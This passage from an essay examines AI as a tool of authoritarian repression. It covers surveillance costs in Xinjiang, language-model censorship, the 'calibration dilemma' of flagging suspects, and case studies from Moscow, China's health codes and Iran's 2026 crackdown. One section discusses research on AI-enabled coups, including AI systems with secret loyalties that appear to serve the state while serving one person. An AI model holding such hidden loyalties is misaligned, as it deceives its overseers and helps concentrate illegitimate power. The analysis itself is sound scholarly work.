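These findings mostly don't conflict. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces with more AI recruit fewer officers, which suggests a lower unit cost for some kinds of monitoring. Pei, Zenz and Leibold describe the size of the whole apparatus, which can cost more in total even if the unit cost falls.

The case of Xinjiang adds a reason for this that was missing from the example of the invented city. Software that flags more suspects can replace officers who watch screens, but it also creates more work for the people who have to visit, question and detain those suspects.

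Pei disagrees with Feldstein on one point. He told Cheung that the idea that high technology saves money is an "unrealistic notion", because the equipment needs constant upkeep. Facial recognition cameras, for example, stop working when they get dirty, and China is dusty. This is a good argument about total spending, especially for indebted local governments, but it is less convincing about unit cost. In the invented city, upkeep would have to cost another $1,285 per feed every year to cancel the saving.

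Pei's stronger argument is about the size of the blacklists. He estimates that two mass surveillance programmes cover between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, just under 1 percent of the population, and that adding another 1 percent could overwhelm the system. If he is right, following a known dissident and keeping track of their plans is still expensive, even though software has made it cheap to find a face in a crowd.

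### Does surveillance replace violence?

A ruler who can identify opponents precisely might need less violence, or might direct it at those opponents more accurately. The research mostly points to the second, though it covers digital surveillance in general, not AI specifically.

In their *Foreign Affairs* article, Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright reported that autocracies that increased digital repression also tended to increase torture and killings of opponents. They concluded that digital tools help a regime decide whom to arrest. The pattern alone can't prove this, since a ruler who feels threatened may increase both digital and violent repression at the same time.

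Xu Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, compared Chinese counties before and after they adopted digital surveillance systems. After adoption, counties arrested more political activists, spent more on public security and provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government that doesn't know who its enemies are has to keep everyone reasonably content, for example with better services. Once it can identify its most determined opponents, it can arrest them and spend less on everybody else. On this account, surveillance may well be cheap for the regime overall, because it can save on schools and clinics even though it spends more on policing.

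In *Repression Technology* (2020), Anita Gohdes found a similar change in the form of violence during the Syrian war. She classified government killings as targeted or untargeted. Targeted killings were more common where people had better internet access, which also gave the state more to monitor. Violence was more indiscriminate where access was limited. In such a war, surveillance may reduce the killing of bystanders without protecting the people the state is looking for.

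### What language models change

Facial recognition can identify people but not their opinions. To monitor opinions, security services have long used keyword filters and human readers. A filter that blocks the name of a banned protest misses jokes that don't use the name, and a human reader who would catch them can read only so many posts a day. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can pick up irony and summarise long conversations. It can do both in many languages, so a government no longer needs a fluent officer for each one.

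Feldstein and Joshi (2026) argue in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* that AI offers authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, and that the falling cost of running advanced models is making AI surveillance available to governments with less money and expertise. They call this the "democratization" of repression.

Feldstein and Joshi's figures show that digital repression increased, but not how much AI contributed. The average country score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. The measure includes disinformation and internet shutdowns, and shutdowns don't require AI. Feldstein and Joshi also write that in 2021 a small number of repressive states were the main users of AI, which is hard to reconcile with the many democracies in Feldstein's own index. They may mean only the use of AI for repression, which the index doesn't measure.

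OpenAI has published more concrete evidence of what security services want from language models. In February 2025, it reported that it had banned accounts, probably run from China, that had used ChatGPT to debug code for a social media monitoring tool. The users said the tool was meant to send Chinese authorities reports about protests in the West. That October, the company described a user who wanted help with a proposal for tracking the movements of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people.

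A proposal doesn't show that a working system exists. These users were also asking an American company's chatbot, where its staff could see them. A security service can avoid this by running a downloadable model on its own computers, so developers' reports will tend to miss the most capable and careful users.

For censorship, the clearest example is a leaked dataset that TechCrunch described in March 2025. It contained 133,000 pieces of Chinese text for a language model meant to flag sensitive content, such as complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. One text used the old saying "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter", which a keyword filter would probably miss. It is not clear who built the system or how well it worked. Beraja and colleagues measured whether there is less protest where the authorities use facial recognition, but nobody has yet done this for language models.

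### If the soldiers are no longer needed

Feldstein's argument about loyalty is that software lets a president clear protesters from a square without relying on a colonel. More recent work considers what happens if the president doesn't need such officers at all.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought, that AI could remove a restraint on anyone trying to seize power. Until now, seizing power has required many people to cooperate, and soldiers and officials can refuse. If AI systems can do their work, a leader could replace them with systems that obey him. Davidson and colleagues also worry about secret loyalties, where someone builds an AI system that appears to serve the state but serves one person.

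Refusal to carry out repression has mattered even in states with excellent surveillance. The Stasi had informants throughout East German society, yet when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the security forces did not shoot. Armed machines that followed orders might have solved the regime's problem that evening, whereas more information would not have helped.

A ruler who replaces people with AI systems comes to depend on the engineers who train the systems, update them and hold the passwords. A handful of engineers might find it easier to plot together than ten thousand soldiers would. The ruler could end up with fewer possible traitors, each far more dangerous, which is why the secret-loyalty problem threatens dictators as well as democracies.

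Current evidence doesn't show anything close to this scenario. Facial recognition can find a protester, but a person still makes the arrest, and the Chinese state still relies on millions of informants. The closest evidence that armed men are being replaced is the drop in police hiring, which doesn't show whether the remaining officers would obey an order to shoot.

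## What limits AI as a tool of repression?

Software that decides whom to suspect can flag innocent people or miss real opponents. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that no government can avoid both errors at once, and that this limits what AI can do for a repressive state. Jason Anastasopoulos teaches public administration at the University of Georgia, and Jie Lian is a research fellow at Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab. Their essay appeared in the *Journal of Democracy*, which had published Feldstein's seven years earlier.

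### The threshold dilemma

Suppose a program gives everyone a score from 0 to 100, depending on whom they call, what they post and where they travel. The police have to choose a threshold above which they act. If they investigate everyone above 60, they will catch most organisers, along with many people whose only link to the opposition is a cousin. Raising the threshold to 95 would leave those people alone but miss careful organisers.

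A low threshold for flagging suspects angers innocent people and overwhelms the police with false alarms, while a high one lets opponents organise undetected. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

The dilemma is worst when threats are rare. In their example, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. If it correctly classifies 99 percent of the threats and 99 percent of everyone else, it flags about ten threats and 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct.

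The police can have people check the AI's alerts, but Anastasopoulos and Lian think the alerts then pile up and the state loses the speed and scale that made AI attractive.

### Would better AI help?

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events". They are right that some trade-off will always remain, since no prediction is perfect. But the arithmetic depends heavily on the error rate, which better software can reduce.

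| | Threats caught (of 10) | Innocent people flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent right on both groups | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Same software, higher threshold | 5 | 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Better software, 0.01 percent false positives | 9.9 | 100 | 1 in 11 |
| Original software plus a second check | 9.8 | 100 | 1 in 11 |

In the second row, an invented case, the police accept missing half of the threats to cut false alarms by 90 percent. This is the dilemma Anastasopoulos and Lian describe. In the third row, the software improves and flags 99 percent fewer innocent people without missing any more real threats.

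A second check that is also 99 percent right has almost the same effect, if it makes different mistakes from the first. But a reviewer who looks at the same misleading phone records may well be misled too.

The number of reviewers a state needs depends on how often it scans. If each check takes an hour, the original system creates about 10,000 hours of work per scan. Five or six full-time reviewers could handle one scan a year. Scanning the state's million people every day would take about 1,250 reviewers, or 14 with the better software. Language models that can read a suspect's messages may reduce these numbers further.

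How much the mistakes matter also depends on how the police respond to a flag and how much the government minds punishing innocent people. Sending text messages to ten thousand people by mistake would be a nuisance, but arresting them would give many families a reason to hate the government. Even that may not deter a regime that wants to frighten a whole population. In Xinjiang, the authorities detained far too many people for this to have been a search for ten in a million.

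In one respect, the example overstates what AI can do. Predicting whether someone will organise a protest next year is harder than identifying a suspect in a photograph, because the answer may depend on things that haven't happened yet. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite no system that predicts dissent with 99 percent accuracy, and such a system probably doesn't exist.

They also concede that AI works well for identifying known individuals in controlled settings, filtering predictable content and sorting leads for human reviewers. Police who already have a list of last year's protesters don't need to find ten unknown people in a million. Much everyday repression targets people the police already know, so the dilemma limits the prediction of unknown opponents far more than the pursuit of known ones.

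### People change their behaviour

Better software would also have to keep up with people trying to avoid it. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the police treat a slogan as a sign of dissent, dissidents will stop using it, and software trained on last month's posts will look for the wrong words.

Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and some activists in Moscow painted their faces to confuse facial recognition. In China in 2022, demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, so censors had no forbidden words to search for.

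But evading surveillance also makes it harder to organise. Someone who leaves her phone at home can't easily find her friends in a crowd or film the police, and a message in a private chat reaches fewer strangers than a public post. A government that drives its opponents into small private groups has therefore hindered them, even if it can no longer read what they write.

### Repression spoils the data

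The third argument is that dictatorships give their software bad data. Local officials hide incidents when leaders demand stability and exaggerate threats when they demand vigilance. The software turns these reports into precise-looking scores, which a ruler may trust more than he should. Companies that sell surveillance systems also overstate how reliable their products are.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, had already argued that AI could weaken autocracies in this way. They were answering the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who thought AI might turn the concentration of information from a weakness of dictatorships into a strength. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, explains their argument that machine learning can't fix data that officials have manipulated to protect their careers, and that autocracies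 have fewer critics who might notice the errors. He admits that these were "plausibility claims" rather than tested findings.

Harari's side is still right that cameras and phone records let the central government monitor a province without asking its governor. Local officials can switch off a camera or mislabel an incident, but faking the movements of a million phones is harder.

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang tested a related problem that comes from citizens rather than officials. People who fear punishment don't write what they think, so the software has few examples of real dissent to learn from. Yang used 10 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo and a Chinese social media company's model for rating how politically sensitive a post is.

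AI became less accurate at censorship where there had been more censorship before, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). The loss of accuracy was greater in crises, when people speak more openly. More data from the same censored source barely helped, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China's censors don't control, improved accuracy significantly.

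That last result suggests a way around the problem, though Feldstein notes that it has limits because the coded language on Weibo may not resemble anything on Twitter. Developers train large language models on text from around the world, including a great deal of uncensored writing. These models may therefore be less vulnerable than the systems Yang had in mind, although his experiment doesn't settle this. The problem also matters much less for facial recognition, since people can't censor their faces except by covering them.

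### Fear does not require accuracy

A system that works poorly can still frighten people into obedience through the chilling effect. Anastasopoulos and Lian agree but call this a "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is watching. They think the bluff is fragile for two reasons. Frightened citizens hide their discontent, so the ruler can't tell how much there is. And once people see the system fail, they may stop fearing it.

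To support the second reason, they cite research on "algorithm aversion", which found that people become less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. This is weak support, because choosing whether to trust a forecast is very different from fearing arrest. When the police detain the wrong man, his neighbours may conclude that the system is unreliable or that anyone could be arrested.

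### Moscow: a man on the metro

The case of Nikolay Glukhin fits the concession better than the dilemma. In 2019, he demonstrated alone on the Moscow metro, and the authorities identified him using the metro's surveillance system. He went to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in his favour in 2023. Anastasopoulos and Lian summarise the judgment as finding that mass facial recognition without strict legal safeguards violates the right to privacy.

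The technology worked as the police intended, and a court imposed the limit. The court could still hear the case because Glukhin had complained before Russia left its jurisdiction in September 2022. The ruling matters for countries that still accept the court's authority, but it gives Russians little protection.

### China: health codes and blank paper

During the pandemic, Chinese apps gave people a green, yellow or red health code. A red code could stop someone from travelling, entering public places or leaving home. Some people got red codes by mistake, with no clear explanation and no workable way to appeal. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite a 2020 Chinese news report about users who ended up in quarantine because of errors in phone location data.

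In 2022, bank customers in Henan province wanted to protest after a corruption scandal left them unable to withdraw their savings. Local officials reportedly turned their Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling. This was deliberate abuse rather than a statistical error, and it shows how useful such a system can be to officials who already know whom they want to stop. But it didn't end the dispute, and a protest over the frozen accounts that July ended in violence.

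Protests against the covid restrictions broke out in several cities in November 2022, and on 7 December the government abruptly lifted many of the rules. The authorities also detained or pressured some protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this cycle of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

The protests show that a state with extensive surveillance can fail to prevent open dissent, but they are weaker evidence about thresholds. People were angry about lockdowns for many reasons, some unrelated to wrong codes, and the government was also under economic strain. Because health codes measured the risk of infection, we can learn little from their errors about how well software can predict who will join a protest.

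Since March 2022, China has required large platforms to give the internet regulator details of their recommendation systems. Anastasopoulos and Lian present this algorithm registry as a sign of the state's struggle with error, but the registered systems choose which posts people see and don't identify suspects for the police.

### Iran: cameras and machine guns

After the "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests began in 2022, Iran installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the compulsory hijab rules. Police and civilians could also use its Nazer app to report women in cars. The system then warned the registered owners, who faced fines and the loss of their vehicles, according to the Stimson Center. Much of this does not require facial recognition. Biometric Update reported that the authorities also combine footage from ordinary traffic and bank cameras with ID and SIM card records.

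Many women kept going out without a hijab. In October 2025, an official in Tehran announced a force of 80,000 trained volunteers to monitor compliance, according to the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026). The cameras could evidently identify offenders but not make them obey, and the state still wanted tens of thousands of people on the streets.

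A much larger challenge followed when protests over the economy began on 28 December 2025 and spread to all 31 provinces. On the evening of 8 January, as millions of people took to the streets, the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines. Security forces fired on crowds with shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns. Amnesty International (2026) called January the deadliest period of repression by the Iranian authorities in its decades of research.

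Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll "may have exceeded thirty thousand", but nobody has documented that many deaths. The government's figure is 3,117. In February, the rights group HRANA published 7,007 names (AvaToday, *HRANA publishes the names of more than seven thousand people killed*, 2026). In September, another group, Iran Human Rights, published a list of more than 4,200 people, which it called a minimum (Radio Farda). The UN's special rapporteur on Iran, Mai Sato, said in January that reports she had received suggested the number might reach tens of thousands (Euronews, 2026). The communications blackout and the lack of independent access make a reliable total impossible for now, but several thousand deaths are well documented.

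Surveillance failed to contain this uprising because the police could not have arrested millions of people, and the state turned to guns instead. The threshold dilemma doesn't explain the failure. It applies when opponents are rare, but in January they filled the streets, so software that flagged everyone in the crowd would have produced few false positives. The blackout probably also deprived the security services of many of the messages they would normally have monitored.

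Lian has since made a related argument in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*. According to the summary on Journal of Democracy's *Jie (Jason) Lian* page, "seeing is not enforcing", and enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey. In Iran that January, however, enough of them obeyed.

None of this shows that surveillance had no effect. Uprisings that the police prevent by arresting the organisers don't make the news, so a list of those that happened makes surveillance look weaker than it is. The Chinese data on facial recognition and protest are better evidence because they include quiet places as well as restless ones. Beraja and colleagues found in these data that the technology reduced unrest.

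Surveillance can also help police after a protest. In *Eyes of Iran*, Abdelilah and Métézeau (2026) used leaked contracts to show that Iranian authorities had secretly acquired FindFace, Russian facial recognition software. One 2020 licence cost about €80,000 and covered searches of recorded images and video for up to 100 million faces. With such software, the police can collect footage during a protest and arrest people weeks later, when the streets are quiet and they have officers to spare.

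A rights group cited by the UN mission estimated that the authorities had arrested more than 50,000 people by mid-February. CircleID reported that researchers and rights groups say the government used phone locations, facial recognition and intercepted online activity to draw up lists of suspects. It is unknown how many of the arrests depended on AI. Nima Fatemi, an Iranian cybersecurity researcher, told Abdelilah and Métézeau that he assumed FindFace was running during the crackdown, but nobody has been able to verify this inside the country.
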